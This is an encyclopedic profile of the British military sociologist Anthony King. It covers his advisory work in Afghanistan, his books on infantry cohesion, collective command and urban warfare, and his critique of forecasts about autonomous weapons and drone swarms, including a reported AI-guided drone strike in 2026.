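# Anthony King, military sociologist: his career, his books on war and his study of military AI

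## Training, university posts and work with the armed forces

Anthony King is a British sociologist who studies armed forces. He has written books on infantry combat, on generals and their staffs, and on fighting in cities. His latest, *AI, Automation, and War* (2025), is about military uses of artificial intelligence. He directs the Strategy and Security Institute at the University of Exeter, a research and teaching centre that General Sir Paul Newton set up at the start of the 2010s. He is Professor of War Studies there, according to *AI, Automation and War*, the National Army Museum's notice for the book's launch. Since about 2004 he has also advised British and NATO headquarters and taught officers.

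His field, military sociology, is the study of armed forces as social groups and organisations, using interviews, observation and history. A military sociologist might ask why a platoon keeps going under fire, why officers from the same college tend to make the same mistakes, or who makes the decisions in a headquarters in practice.

### From football to war

King studied Archaeology and Anthropology at Cambridge, specialising in social anthropology, and graduated in 1989. He then took a master's degree in political science at the University of Michigan (1989–91). During the degree he kept up his anthropology by working on a Native Canadian reserve in British Columbia. In 1992 he began a doctorate at Salford on the Premier League, English football's new top division, and how people consumed the game. He finished it in 1995 and became a lecturer in sociology at Liverpool. In 1997 he moved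 to Exeter, where he headed the department from 2006 to 2009. These dates come from his University of Exeter staff profile, *Professor Anthony King*.

King left Exeter in about 2016 to take up the Chair of War Studies at Warwick. According to the biographical note to his essay *The Twenty-First Century General*, written before September 2017, he had spent "almost two decades" at Exeter. He returned there in 2023 to run the institute, and the announcement on its site, the University of Exeter's *SSI News and Events*, is dated 6 November.

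King has studied both football hooligans and staff officers. His University of Exeter profile connects these subjects through his interest in "exclusive social groups", a phrase that covers football fans, infantry soldiers and military headquarters. Such groups distinguish sharply between members and outsiders, and members hold one another to the group's own standards of conduct. Anthropologists usually study a group like this by spending a long time with it and observing. King's early work in social theory is also relevant to the study of such groups. In 2004 he published a book on structure and agency, the debate over how far social arrangements, rather than individual choices, explain what people do.

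The attacks of 11 September 2001 led King to study war. In 2005–06 the Economic and Social Research Council, Britain's public funder of social science, funded his study of Europe's rapid reaction forces with £46,000. The British Academy gave him a small grant for work on NATO in 2007–08. In September 2009 King wrote that he had worked with the British forces for five years and had watched them on operations in Kabul and Basra.

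Much of King's work concerns the army division and the people in its headquarters. A division consists of several brigades, each with several thousand soldiers, and King puts the twentieth-century division at about 20,000 soldiers. Brigades and divisions each have a headquarters, made up of the commander and the staff officers who gather information, make plans and write the orders.

### Kandahar

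From early 2008 King contributed to Britain's new counter-insurgency doctrine, the official guidance on fighting an armed movement that lives among the population. His material went into a chapter on political and social analysis. He was then invited to southern Afghanistan.

The fullest account of what he did there is the University of Exeter's impact statement, *Understanding and Influencing Military Transformation and Operations*. British universities submit these case studies to the national research assessment to show that their research has had effects outside academia. Departments gain reputation and money from good ones, so the document is advocacy, but it gives names and dates that readers can check.

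King worked at the headquarters of NATO's Regional Command South, in Kandahar, from October 2009 to November 2010. An American officer explained in an interview for CGSC, the US Army's staff college, that a regional command was in effect a division. Britain's 6th Division supplied the core staff and the commander, Major-General Nick Carter. King joined the headquarters' Prism Cell, whose job was to give Carter non-military and critical advice.

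King did fieldwork in southern Afghanistan in November and December 2009 and used it to produce what Exeter calls the first full socio-political analysis of the south. He then wrote a plan for political engagement. Until then, NATO's strategy had aimed only at winning local people's consent to a centralised Afghan state, an aim Exeter calls quite unrealistic. King recommended that the headquarters deal with the local power-brokers, who already ran the south through networks of personal followers, and build a political campaign through those networks. Military operations were to serve that campaign.

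Exeter claims that the headquarters put the concept into practice in the 2010 campaign to secure Kandahar City. The head of the Prism Cell wrote that King's contribution "cannot be overstated", and the chief of staff wrote that his plan had "influenced strategic thinking". Both men were writing to the university, and King had worked as an adviser in their headquarters.

King described the campaign a year later in *The Kandahar prison break exposes holes in Nato's strategy* (Prospect, 2011), and his account does not fit easily with Exeter's claim. He wrote that Operation Moshtarak set up three rings of security around the city centre, with checkpoints, police stations and long barriers in the countryside, alongside air assaults and "massive rocket bombardments". He did not mention a political campaign directing all this. If the headquarters did adopt his plan, force does not seem to have been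 secondary.

On 25 April 2011, nearly 500 Taliban prisoners escaped through a tunnel from a prison five kilometres from the government buildings in central Kandahar. King argued that an escape on that scale needed high-level collusion from Afghan security forces and local politicians. He thought the military operation had probably threatened the autonomy of tribal, political and business leaders, and that some of them had sided with the Taliban to restore the old order. He called the main setback political. Brookings' *The Taliban Jailbreak and Afghanistan's Future* put more weight on the military consequences, since the escape could refill the ranks of middle-level commanders whom NATO had been trying to remove.

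The leaders King suspected of collusion were the same sort of people he had advised NATO to work through. The headquarters may have followed his advice too little and driven potential partners to the other side by building checkpoints across their territory. Alternatively, the power-brokers might have played both sides whatever NATO did. King inferred the collusion from the size of the escape, which is not enough to show which explanation is right.

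### The case against British command

King is known as a critic mainly for his writing on Helmand, a province which borders Kandahar and where British troops had been fighting since 2006.

The first piece appeared in Prospect in September 2009, the month before he joined Carter's headquarters. It criticised "cracking on", the British soldier's determination to keep going regardless. In a passage reprinted in Small Wars Journal's *Why We're Getting it Wrong in Afghanistan* (2009), King called this the army's greatest quality and possibly its greatest weakness. *Why we're getting it wrong* (2009), a post on the blog Defence of the Realm, closely follows the rest of his argument. Sandhurst teaches new army officers that a firm but mistaken move under fire is better than standing still. King thought this was right for a platoon. But he argued that the Joint Services Command and Staff College,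 which prepares officers for higher command, reinforced the same habit by rewarding speed and quantity of output over thought, so commanders felt they had to act in any situation. Funding concerns made this worse, because it is hard to cut a regiment that has just fought hard and taken casualties. King wanted the armed forces to judge commanders by their political contribution to a campaign instead of the number of air assaults they had launched.

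His 2010 article in *International Affairs*, "Understanding the Helmand Campaign", made the case in detail. The blog post *read the whole thing* quotes it at length. The modest original plan for 2006 was for 16 Air Assault Brigade to hold a triangle of ground between its base at Camp Bastion, the provincial capital Lashkar Gah and the town of Gereshk. The brigade had 3,500 troops, only 600 of them infantry. Almost at once, the governor of Helmand warned that towns further out were about to fall, and the brigade's commander, Ed Butler, spread his force across seven main positions covering about 600 square miles. The small garrisons could hold no more than a narrow strip around their own walls.

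King considered the possible reasons for this and rejected most of them. NATO had applied little pressure to disperse, and two senior generals, one British and one American, opposed it. The British officers knew they were short of men. That left professional culture as the explanation. King's best evidence is the decision to enter the town of Sangin. On 19 June 2006 Butler gave Stuart Tootal, who commanded the battalion of paratroopers, 90 minutes to decide, and Tootal agreed within 20. Tootal later explained that "we were Paras" and that paratroopers were meant for difficult and risky tasks. The company went in for a planned 24 hours but did not leave until early July, and the battlegroup remained under siege there until the end of its tour. King added that each later brigade mounted its own big operation during its six-month tour, with little continuity between tours.

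King's cultural explanation is stronger than most because he had a commander's own words about his motives and a workable alternative that the brigade had already planned. Without such evidence, an explanation from culture can be too easy, because almost any decision will fit it afterwards. His argument is weaker as a verdict on the whole campaign. Theo Farrell and Stuart Gordon, writing at about the same time in *COIN machine* ("COIN" is military shorthand for counter-insurgency), agreed that the early strategy was flawed but found that the British had since corrected it, gained resources and become significantly better at counter-insurgency. The two accounts overlap more than their tone suggests, since King too thought by 2010 that the army was turning back towards its original plan.

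A second article in the same journal, "Military Command in the Last Decade" (2011), dealt with command more generally. According to Exeter, the two articles suggest that regimental tradition, rivalry between the services and a taste for high-intensity warfare may have undermined British performance in Iraq and Afghanistan.

In November 2010 the House of Commons Defence Committee asked King for written and oral evidence for its inquiry into operations in Afghanistan, and a former Defence Secretary cited the Helmand paper twice in testimony to it. In 2013 the paper appeared on the reading list that the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the British armed forces, recommends to military personnel.

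### Teaching and claims of influence

From 2011 King briefed successive brigades on the politics of Helmand before they deployed, and in September 2013 he mentored the last task force to go. In 2012 the staff college appointed him to its new advisory panel, three years after he had attacked its teaching.

University of Exeter figures, which run to about 2013, give an idea of how many officers heard him:

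| Audience | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Advanced Command and Staff Course (middle-ranking officers) | 350 a year, 1,400 since 2010 |
| Higher Command and Staff Course (senior officers, diplomats and officials) | 120 since 2011 |
| Royal Marines young officers | 60 a year since 2010 |
| Counter-insurgency course at Exeter | 25 a year since 2010 |

These figures only record attendance, so they are not evidence for Exeter's further claim that King has shaped the strategic thinking of this growing cohort.

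The University of Warwick made larger claims for the following years in its own impact statement, *Command, Leadership and Urban Operations*. It says the headquarters of 3 Division, Britain's reaction force, increased its staff by almost 50% after adopting King's recommendations. The army also improved its urban training at Copehill Down, a mock village on Salisbury Plain, through changes he suggested. He advised the Royal Marines on reforming their culture and helped them prepare to admit women in 2019. Warwick also credits him with more than 60 talks to British and NATO audiences and seven policy papers.

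The staff increase is the most concrete item and shows that someone listened, though a bigger headquarters is not necessarily a better one. In a lecture reported in Royal Signals' *Something Rotten*, Jim Storr, a retired British officer who writes on command, argued for smaller headquarters, clearer intent and more trust in skilled individuals, and doubted that additional staff were the answer. Warwick offers no measure of how 3 Division performed before and after the increase.

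### Access and independence

King needed access to the armed forces for this research. His book on command draws on interviews with many leading generals and on observation inside divisional headquarters. For the AI book he interviewed 126 people in armed forces, defence ministries, think tanks and technology companies, according to India's World's *AI, Automation, and War*. The armed forces can withdraw such access, and a scholar who spends time in a headquarters may come to see its problems as the officers there do. The historian and retired US Marine colonel Allan Millett (2020), reviewing the command book, described King's earlier work as that of "a British army contractor". The label is a little unfair to the research, because the grants that Exeter lists came from the research council, the British Academy and the Nuffield Foundation, a charity. The largest was £187,000 for work on combat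 and cohesion.

King continued to criticise the British army while he had access to it, and he did not lose that access. He attacked its commanders in print a month before joining a British-led headquarters, and published the Helmand article while he still belonged to that headquarters. He was not unusual in having such close ties. Farrell, who judged the Helmand campaign more kindly, reviewed the British-led reconstruction team there for a government unit in the autumn of 2009, according to the biographical note to his *The Battle for Helmand*.

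Even so, there are signs that King softened his criticism. The brigades he criticised in 2010 had served before Carter took over in the south. In July of that year, while still attached to Carter's headquarters, he responded to the Guardian's publication of leaked war files with an article in Prospect, *The leaks won't stop the Afghan war*. He conceded that politics had "always taken a back seat to force" but insisted that the leaks did not prove the campaign would fail. The article doesn't mention his attachment, and the magazine's author page, *Anthony King*, describes him only as a professor of sociology at Exeter. Ten months later, after the attachment had ended, he wrote that the surge "has been and will be of limited utility". By then the prison break had given him new evidence, so the end of his attachment may not explain the change in tone.

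Carter reappears in the 2019 book as an example of modern command, a general whose deputies acted "for him – or rather as him", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Command*. In the essay he wrote on moving to Warwick, King complained that critics of the generals had often failed to appreciate how much harder the job had become, and he called the new style of command "proven in Iraq and Afghanistan". The word "proven" is surprising given his Helmand article, unless he meant only that such headquarters could coordinate a complicated operation, regardless of how the campaign turned out.

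King has been consistently hard on institutions, their training and their budgets, but noticeably gentler with the commanders he worked beside. Apart from any question of loyalty, his advisory work also complicates his evidence. Warwick says 3 Division reorganised its headquarters on his recommendation. If so, the new structure is not independent support for his account of how command is changing.

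## The books on infantry combat, command and urban warfare

In *The Transformation of Europe's Armed Forces* (2011), King argued that smaller, more professional forces were replacing mass citizen armies, and that they trained and fought together across national borders, according to the University of Exeter's summary. He disagreed with scholars who thought Europe's armies had done little more than shrink after the Cold War. He then studied that change in the infantry platoon, the divisional headquarters and the city, writing a book on each.

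### What holds a platoon together

Sociologists have often explained soldiers' willingness to keep fighting by their friendships. In 1948 Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz argued that the German army had fought so well in the Second World War because its men belonged to close "primary groups" and would not let their comrades down. Later researchers described the initiation rites and other male rituals through which soldiers form such groups. A review of King's book on command on Wavell Room, a British military affairs website, calls this explanation the "Band of Brothers" thesis. Other scholars put more weight on patriotism.

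King set out his alternative in an article, *The Word of Command* (2006), for which he observed Royal Marines in training. He accepted that comradeship mattered but thought it could not explain how soldiers act together under fire. Football hooligans have many of the same male rituals but could not carry out an infantry attack, which soldiers can do because they have practised it.

One of the drills he watched was the section attack. A section has eight soldiers in two teams of four, called Charlie and Delta, which carry similar weapons. One team shoots to force the enemy into cover while the other moves. In the exercise King described, the section came under fire and took cover behind a bank by a road, about 200 metres from the enemy position. The commander sent Charlie forward and to the left, to a better firing position, and led Delta up a ditch towards the enemy.

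A training sergeant taught the young officers to run the whole attack with three short commands. "Final position" meant that Charlie was to stay where it was and keep firing until Delta had made its assault. "Point of fire" was the spot from which two of Delta's soldiers covered the last few metres. "Break down" meant that the commander and one other soldier were to clear the position. Each phrase stands for a long set of instructions and works only if all eight people have rehearsed them together.

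King then looked for the same behaviour in combat. On the night of 19–20 March 2003, marines of 40 Commando landed at an oil facility on Iraq's Al-Faw peninsula, expecting little resistance, and found about 100 Iraqi soldiers. A corporal launched a textbook section attack. Marines who took no part said afterwards that hearing the familiar commands had given them confidence.

His best evidence comes from a support unit on the same operation. Just before the operation began, the unit's machine-gunners and anti-tank soldiers got into a large brawl on board HMS Ocean. When the Iraqis ambushed them on 30 March, the anti-tank soldiers carried ammunition to the machine guns, and machine-gunners fired the anti-tank missiles when necessary. This case separates friendship from performance, which is hard to do. But it's a single unit, and the men were all Royal Marines, who would still have shared that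 identity after the brawl.

In *The Combat Soldier*, King (2013) extended the argument to Western infantry from the First World War to Afghanistan. He claimed that the platoons of the mass armies typically performed poorly. Their soldiers often had too little training, so armies appealed to manhood, nationality and patriotic duty to get them to fight at all. Professional soldiers, in his account, rely on training and on pride in their competence, and they become friends with people who are good at the job.

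### The argument over the word "cohesion"

In 2007 Guy Siebold, an American researcher on military groups, replied to the 2006 article in the journal *Armed Forces & Society*. He defined cohesion in terms of relationships, above all trust among a group's members, whereas King uses the word for combat performance itself. *The Misconceived Construct of Task Cohesion*, a later article supporting Siebold's side, objects that joint performance of a task is one of the results researchers want to predict, while cohesion is a possible predictor of those results.

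This complaint is fair, because if cohesion is good performance, then "cohesive units perform well" is true by definition. King avoids the circularity by naming training as the cause, but his definition makes it awkward to ask whether two equally well-trained platoons would fight differently if the members of one trusted each other more. Answering that would require measuring the bonds between soldiers separately from their performance.

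Ilmari Käihkö and Peter Haldén, in *Full-Spectrum Social Science for a Broader View on Cohesion* (2020), called the exchange "a classroom example" of scholars ignoring each other's comments. King, in *Broadening the Perspective on Military Cohesion* (2021), wrote that bonds between soldiers were "crucial" to their motivation. The remaining disagreement, about how much those bonds add once soldiers know their drills, is narrower than the tone of the debate suggests.

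Käihkö also objected that the debate had taken Western states and their armies for granted. King replied that studies of other forces supported him. The Kurdish Peshmerga, who lacked training, relied on nationalism much as the conscript armies had. In Charles Taylor's Liberia, ordinary soldiers shut out of the rewards had little reason to take risks, and even elite units with large rewards were unwilling to fight, so money could not replace training or conviction. Käihkö (2021), in *Toward Strategic Cohesion*, answered that *The Combat Soldier* was still a book about modern, Western, state forces. Judging by the evidence in the book, Käihkö is right, and King had said as much in it.

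King's remarks about American troops are more of a problem for his theory. He wrote that their patriotism was obvious to anyone who spent time with them, and that it helps explain why they generally fought better than their NATO allies. The allies he studied were also professionals, so if patriotism explains part of the difference, it remained important after conscription ended.

### Women in the infantry

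King concluded that if competence holds a platoon together, a soldier's sex matters only where it affects competence. The United States and Britain were then still arguing about whether to admit women to the infantry, as Canada already had. In *Here's Why Women in Combat Will Work*, King (2014) answered Anna Simons, an American anthropologist who believed that men in combat need a comradeship available only in all-male groups. He replied that such comradeship belonged to the conscript armies and had an ugly side, including bullying, atrocities and veterans who let newcomers die.

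His evidence came from interviews with soldiers who had served beside women in Iraq and Afghanistan. One Canadian opposed having women in combat units but said he "would happily serve with Trish". British paratroopers and marines said similar things, one of them about a medic who carried the same weight as the men. These interviews show that men can accept a woman who has proved herself, but they are weaker evidence about mixed platoons in general, because the women were few and exceptional.

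King expected women to remain few in the infantry. He wanted the physical tests kept as they were, and King (2013), in *Women in Battle*, estimated that women could make up no more than 1% of the infantry at the time. King (2016), in *The Female Combat Soldier*, also described a prejudiced military culture that often classes women as "sluts" or "bitches" and so denies them equality. This prejudice is hard to reconcile with his claim that professional soldiers judge one another purely on competence. Soldiers may exempt a woman they consider competent while remaining just as prejudiced against women in general.

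In 2015 the US Marine Corps directly compared mixed and all-male units on the same tasks, and the all-male units did better on 69% of them. Critics pointed out that many of the men had more infantry experience, which should make a large difference according to King's theory. The Pentagon opened all ground combat roles to women later that year.

The policy is now in doubt again. Shortly before becoming US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth said of it, "It hasn't made us more effective", and he has since ordered a new study. *Hegseth ordered a new study of women in combat* (Kehrt, 2026) reported that critics suspected the Pentagon had designed the study to reach one conclusion, though researchers told Kehrt that a study would make sense if there was at least anecdotal evidence of problems in mixed units. In October campaigners were suing for records of the study's scope, methods and intended use,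 according to *Groups seek clarity on motive behind Pentagon's study of women in combat* (Terrill, 2026).

### Who decides in a headquarters

*Command* (2019) makes a similar argument about generals. For King, to command is to define a mission and manage how the force carries it out. He argues that twentieth-century generals kept these decisions largely to themselves, with the help of a small staff, while today's generals share them with deputies, staff officers and subordinate commanders. He calls this collective command. The argument was his answer to critics of the generals' record in Iraq and Afghanistan.

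He argues this is because the problem of command has shifted from scale to scope. A division on the Western Front in the First World War held less than three kilometres of line, and its battles were bloody but mechanically simple. By the end of the Cold War, a division held about 15 kilometres. A modern division has to combine ground fighting with air power, cyber operations, public information and local politics, often alongside allies, so there are many more decisions to make.

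Erwin Rommel, who commanded a German armoured division in France in 1940, is one of King's examples of the heroic general who monopolised decisions and sometimes led from the front. By contrast, when the US 1st Marine Division advanced on Baghdad under James Mattis in 2003, it fought along its whole 90-mile length, mostly in towns, so no general could have supervised all the fighting in person.

The case for collective command rests more on the variety of tasks than on distance. Ninety miles was the length of a column on the move, while the figures for the earlier wars measure the width of a front, so the two are not directly comparable. Rommel's division also ended up strung out along the roads of northern France, and he went on commanding in his own way.

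The counter-insurgency wars of the mid-twentieth century raise a difficulty for King's argument that complicated operations lead to collective command. He gives a chapter to divisions in Kenya, Algeria and Vietnam. In Algiers in 1957, a French parachute division was policing a city of 900,000 people, which was a complicated and political job. If King is right, collective command should have begun to appear in these wars. He could answer that those generals had no cyber operations and far less information to deal with. An American veteran of Iraq, who reviewed the book for the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, thought the chapter missed a different point, that an army's methods have to fit the values of the society it comes from and that defeat normally follows when they don't.

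Whether the change is as general as King says depends partly on what counts as command. British doctrine defines it as "the authority vested in a member of the armed forces" to direct a force. An essay for the Australian Army Research Centre starts from that definition and concludes that the practice of command may have changed while the underlying theory has not. King's evidence fits this reading well, because the generals he describes share the work of making decisions, but one officer still holds the authority and answers for the result.

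Millett thought *Command* was "two loosely connected books", one about generals in recent wars and the other about generalship imagined as a collective enterprise. King's observations come from Western divisions, and the wars in which he considers collective command proven were against enemies with no air force and little heavy artillery to destroy a large headquarters. Against Russia or China, a headquarters full of people and radios would be a target. King acknowledges complaints that collective command is slow and blurs responsibility, but sees no other way to coordinate so many activities. That may be true of stabilisation campaigns but not of every war.

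### Why armies fight in towns

In *Urban Warfare in the Twenty-First Century* (2021), King argued that the shrinking of armies helps explain this century's urban battles. He also accepted the usual explanation, that cities have grown and offer cover from aircraft and sensors.

A conscript army of millions could form a continuous front across open country, and most of the fighting took place there. A small army can't do this, so both sides converge on the places that matter most. Some are capitals, but many are small towns with a bridge or a rail junction, which an attacker can't safely bypass because the garrison could come out and cut its supply lines. Once inside, the two forces fight over particular districts and strongpoints in what King calls micro-sieges. In one example, from 2008, American-led forces built a concrete wall across part of Sadr City, a district of Baghdad. Knight notes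 in *Book Review* that King knowingly departs from the historical meaning of a siege, which is to cut a place off completely.

King, in *Why we will fight in cities*, a set of lecture slides, gives figures for the size of armies, shown here in thousands of soldiers with his own rounded percentages:

| Army | 1991 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 700 | 500 | −28% |
| United Kingdom | 160 | 82 | −50% |
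| France | 296 | 110 | −60% |
| Russia (Soviet Union in 1991) | 3,400 | 395 | −90% |
| China | 3,000 | 975 | −70% |
| Iraq | 383 | 64 | −84% |
| Syria | 300 | 178 | −40% |
| Israel | 141 | 176 | +24% |

The Russian and Chinese rows probably exaggerate the fall, because the 1991 figures appear to cover all the armed services and the 2018 figures only the land forces. The general trend is still clear. Israel is the exception. Its army grew, yet it has fought some of the heaviest urban battles of the period in Gaza. Force size cannot be the main reason for those battles. Gaza is small and densely built up, and Hamas was based in it.

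Iraq is a neater comparison. In 1991, 16 coalition divisions faced 42 Iraqi divisions, mostly in the desert. In 2003, five coalition divisions faced four Iraqi ones, and much of the fighting moved into towns. But the aims had also changed. The coalition of 1991 wanted the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, while the invaders of 2003 had to take Baghdad to bring down the government.

The explanation works better for insurgencies. King (2022), in *Urban insurgency in the twenty-first century*, pointed out that the cities of the 1950s were already large enough to hide guerrillas. Those who tried to operate there rarely lasted, because governments could send in large numbers of troops. In April 1954 the British sent 20,000 soldiers into Nairobi, a city of about 100,000 people, to clear out the Mau Mau rebels. Few armies today could come near that ratio of one soldier for every five inhabitants. The political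 scientist Stephen Biddle had independently reached a similar view, that a government's greater numbers would have crushed a mid-century rebel group that tried to hold ground.

William Owen, a British military writer, objected that urban battles were common in the twentieth century too, and that defenders tend to lose more men in them than attackers. He cited work by David Rowlands based on 78 British trials of urban combat from 1982, in which defending infantry without support lost three soldiers for every one the attackers lost. King replied in Wavell Room's *Urban is Not Exceptional* (2023) that the trials involved a few buildings at most, while defenders of a real town can hide, move between buildings and counter-attack. He gave the example of Kyiv in 2022, where a smaller Ukrainian force inflicted much heavier losses than it suffered. He accepted that armies still fight in the open,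 and that Ukraine's Kharkiv counter-offensive succeeded because its troops could manoeuvre there.

Ukraine is the hardest test of King's theory. The opening months fit it well. The Red Army that drove the Germans out in 1943–44 had more than three million soldiers and formed a front across the whole country. Russia invaded in 2022 with about 190,000, who headed for Kyiv, Kharkiv, Mariupol and other cities. But by the end of that year, the two armies were digging in along a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres, much of it across farmland, which conflicts with the heading "Disappearance of Fronts" in King's slides.

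This partly fits his reasoning, since both countries mobilised, their armies grew, and larger armies can hold longer lines. But troops were sparse along much of the line, and mines, artillery and drones did much of what massed infantry had once done. If a small force can hold open country in that way, shrinking armies need not lead to more fighting in towns.

King kept his thesis in the second edition, which Progressive Geographies' *Anthony King, Urban Warfare in the Twenty-First Century* (2025) dates to May 2025, and added Mariupol, Bakhmut and Gaza as sieges. According to Small Wars Journal's *Book Review* (2025), he argues that manoeuvre has given way to "a grinding war of position", partly because of the threat from sensors and precision weapons. He is right that the fighting is grinding, but it was also positional in the trenches between the towns, which suggests that the sensors and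 weapons explain more of it than the towns do. The more modest claim that towns such as Bakhmut attract the most intense fighting, even on a long front, still holds.

### From cities to AI

King came to AI through these two subjects. Soon after the urban book appeared, he wrote in Wavell Room's *Artificial Intelligence and the Urban Battle* that AI was more likely to intensify the micro-siege than to end it. The British army was shrinking to 72,000 regular soldiers and could not sustain heavy losses, so he expected it to use drones and AI to help small teams survive against opponents in fortified buildings, who might have the same equipment.

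The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, then gave him a Major Research Fellowship to study AI and urban operations. By 2023, his interest had moved towards the headquarters. Generals had dealt with having too many decisions to make by adding deputies and staff. King (2023), in *AI At War*, now argued that people alone could not process the digital information coming in from a battlefield, and that headquarters would need algorithms to do it, with data scientists and engineers working in the command posts.

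## Why King doubts that autonomous weapons will take over the battlefield

When King began to study military AI, most academic writing on the subject was about weapons. A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack. A drone swarm is many drones that coordinate with one another, so operators don't have to fly each one individually. Writers often discuss the two together, although a drone can choose its own target without being part of a swarm, and a person can still choose the targets that a swarm attacks.

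King accepts that some weapons already work automatically. For decades, warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles without a person firing them. But he doubts that autonomous weapons, and swarms in particular, will replace soldiers in land battles.

### The case for expecting them

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, put the opposing case in a BBC Reith lecture in Manchester in November 2021. His main argument is that an army can only use as many piloted drones as it has pilots, but a few people could launch thousands of drones that find their own targets. Russell argued in Zeta Alpha's *Why cheap autonomous weapons shouldn't be conceived* that very large swarms would therefore amount to weapons of mass destruction. In the lecture, he imagined small armed drones killing all the men of fighting age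 in a city and leaving the buildings intact. An attacker with that aim could tolerate many mistakes, so the drones would not need to be very good at telling people apart.

Russell wrote in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that such weapons "exist now". Whether they do depends on how "autonomous" is defined. He told a House of Lords committee that Britain sets a much higher standard for the term than other countries do. He argued that Britain's promise never to deploy autonomous weapons therefore rules out only "weapons that may never exist".

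In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, who used to work on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, asked what would happen when a Predator drone had as much autonomy as Google's self-driving car. Kenneth Payne of King's College London, in *I, Warbot* (2021), expected machines to outclass people in combat, where speed and accuracy matter most, but to be limited as strategists.

These writers disagree with one another too. Scharre criticised *Slaughterbots*, a film Russell helped to make about killer drones, and defended his criticism in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018). Scott, in *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, objected that Russell's lecture treated killer robots as the only military use of AI. Scott expected its use in supply and planning to matter more, which is close to King's view.

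King sometimes makes his opponents sound more certain than they were. In his 2023 review of Scharre's next book, *Four Battlegrounds*, King wrote that Scharre once thought AI would "inevitably" lead to lethal autonomy. But in the sentence King quoted from *Army of None*, Scharre wrote only that machines "may" make life and death decisions. King also wrote that Scharre had "substantially changed his mind". *Four Battlegrounds* is about competition between the United States and China for data, computing power, talent and institutions, so Scharre may have written about a different topic without changing his view.

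### Three mistakes

In *Robot Wars*, King (2024) argued that scholars overrate drone swarms, overlook how much the swarms depend on other weapons, and wrongly assume that swarms favour the attacker. He submitted the article in March 2023 and the journal accepted it in January 2024, so most of its technical evidence is now at least three years old.

King thought people had read too much into drone demonstrations. In October 2016 the US Defense Department released 103 small Perdix drones from fighter jets and credited them with "collective decision-making" and "self-healing", the ability of a group to reorganise when it loses members. The US Army later flew 97 drones at Fort Irwin, its training area in California. But according to King's *Digital Targeting* (2024), the army had programmed that flight in advance and designated the target. Flying many drones together does not show that they can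 find an enemy who is hiding, jamming their signals or shooting at them.

King's example for the second mistake was Sadr City, where American forces fought a Shia militia in 2008. The Americans had armed drones and helicopters to hunt the teams firing rockets at the government district, but they also needed tanks, infantry and engineers, who built the concrete wall that kept the rocket teams out of range. He also looked at the Ukrainian towns of Rubizhne and Severodonetsk, which Russia captured in 2022, largely with artillery.

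Parts of this argument have held up better than others. By September 2026, drones and other uncrewed systems were causing nearly 90% of Russia's front-line casualties, according to *Episode 128*, a podcast from the London defence think tank RUSI with the retired American general David Petraeus. Drones have therefore taken over much of the killing that artillery did in 2022. But they still can't occupy a town, and most have human pilots.

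King argued that defenders can use drones too. He was answering those who expect autonomy to favour the attacker because machines react quickly, can arrive in large numbers and put no crew at risk. He cited Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist, who held that defence is the stronger form of war, and the battle of Mosul in 2016–17, in which Islamic State used small drones against the Iraqi troops attacking the city.

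Evidence from the war in Ukraine has supported King on this point. Petraeus said that a dense zone of surveillance and strike drones along the front had effectively stopped traditional armoured attacks. Autonomy also helps with air defence. Varenikova (2026) reported in *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* that Ukraine had destroyed dozens of Russian drones with AI-driven systems. But this evidence is about defending a front line, while Russell was worried about attacks on civilians, who have no such defences.

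### Hume and prediction

King also had a philosophical objection to forecasts about swarms. In *Digital Targeting*, he quoted the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that people observe only that two things have always gone together, never that one causes the other, and that nothing guarantees the pattern will continue. King concluded that there is "no evidence about the future", so any prediction is speculation. He proposed to study what armies had already done with AI, and chose two cases, from 2020 and 2022.

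Hume's argument applies to every prediction, so if it rules out forecasting that swarms will spread, it also rules out King's own forecasts. In the same article, King suggested that his two cases might show how armed forces would use AI over "the next decade". In 2023 he had written that there was "little chance" of swarms replacing troops.

The objection is useful as a more modest claim, that a demonstration is weak evidence about combat and researchers should look at what armies do. But looking at what armies do will always be a slow way to detect a new weapon, because there is nothing to study until someone has used it. King allowed for this in *Digital Targeting*, where he wrote that autonomous weapons would probably become more important.

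### Unfamiliar surroundings

King's main technical argument is that machine learning is brittle. A program learns by finding patterns in examples, and it may fail when it meets something the examples did not cover. In his 2023 review he went further and wrote that "even the tiniest change" in the surroundings or the data makes such a program useless. Towns would be especially hard for drones because soldiers and civilians mix there and the situation keeps changing. He could see no obvious data for training a swarm to operate there.

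In *Robot Wars*, King used Scharre's comparison with self-driving cars to argue the opposite. He cited a 2014 report on obstacles that Google's cars could not yet handle and a 2016 report on the first crash caused by one of them. Google's project has since become Waymo, which now carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel and reports that they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

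Waymo's driverless cars now cope with city streets that change all the time, so King's remark about the tiniest change is no longer tenable. A weaker version is still tenable, because unusual situations still cause errors, and driverless cars have had difficulty with roadworks and emergency scenes. An enemy will create such situations on purpose, whereas other drivers mostly follow the rules and do not try to fool the car. Waymo's success therefore doesn't prove that drones can cope with combat, though the failures of 2014 didn't rule it out either.

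### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. The New York Times investigated the attack in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). Ukrainian officials and drone experts concluded that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and that once it was close, its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise.

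The investigators found no antenna through which an operator could have controlled the drones used in these attacks. They found a minicomputer that cost only a few hundred dollars, and the American company Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it was one of its products. The Russians had not encrypted the computer, so the Ukrainians could examine its target-recognition code and the terrain images that the drone used for navigation.

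The public evidence has gaps. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) pointed out that the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The reporters saw two other drones, which had failed to explode. The account of how the software worked also comes from one side in the war. Still, the missing antennas and the onboard computers are physical evidence that fits the Ukrainian explanation well.

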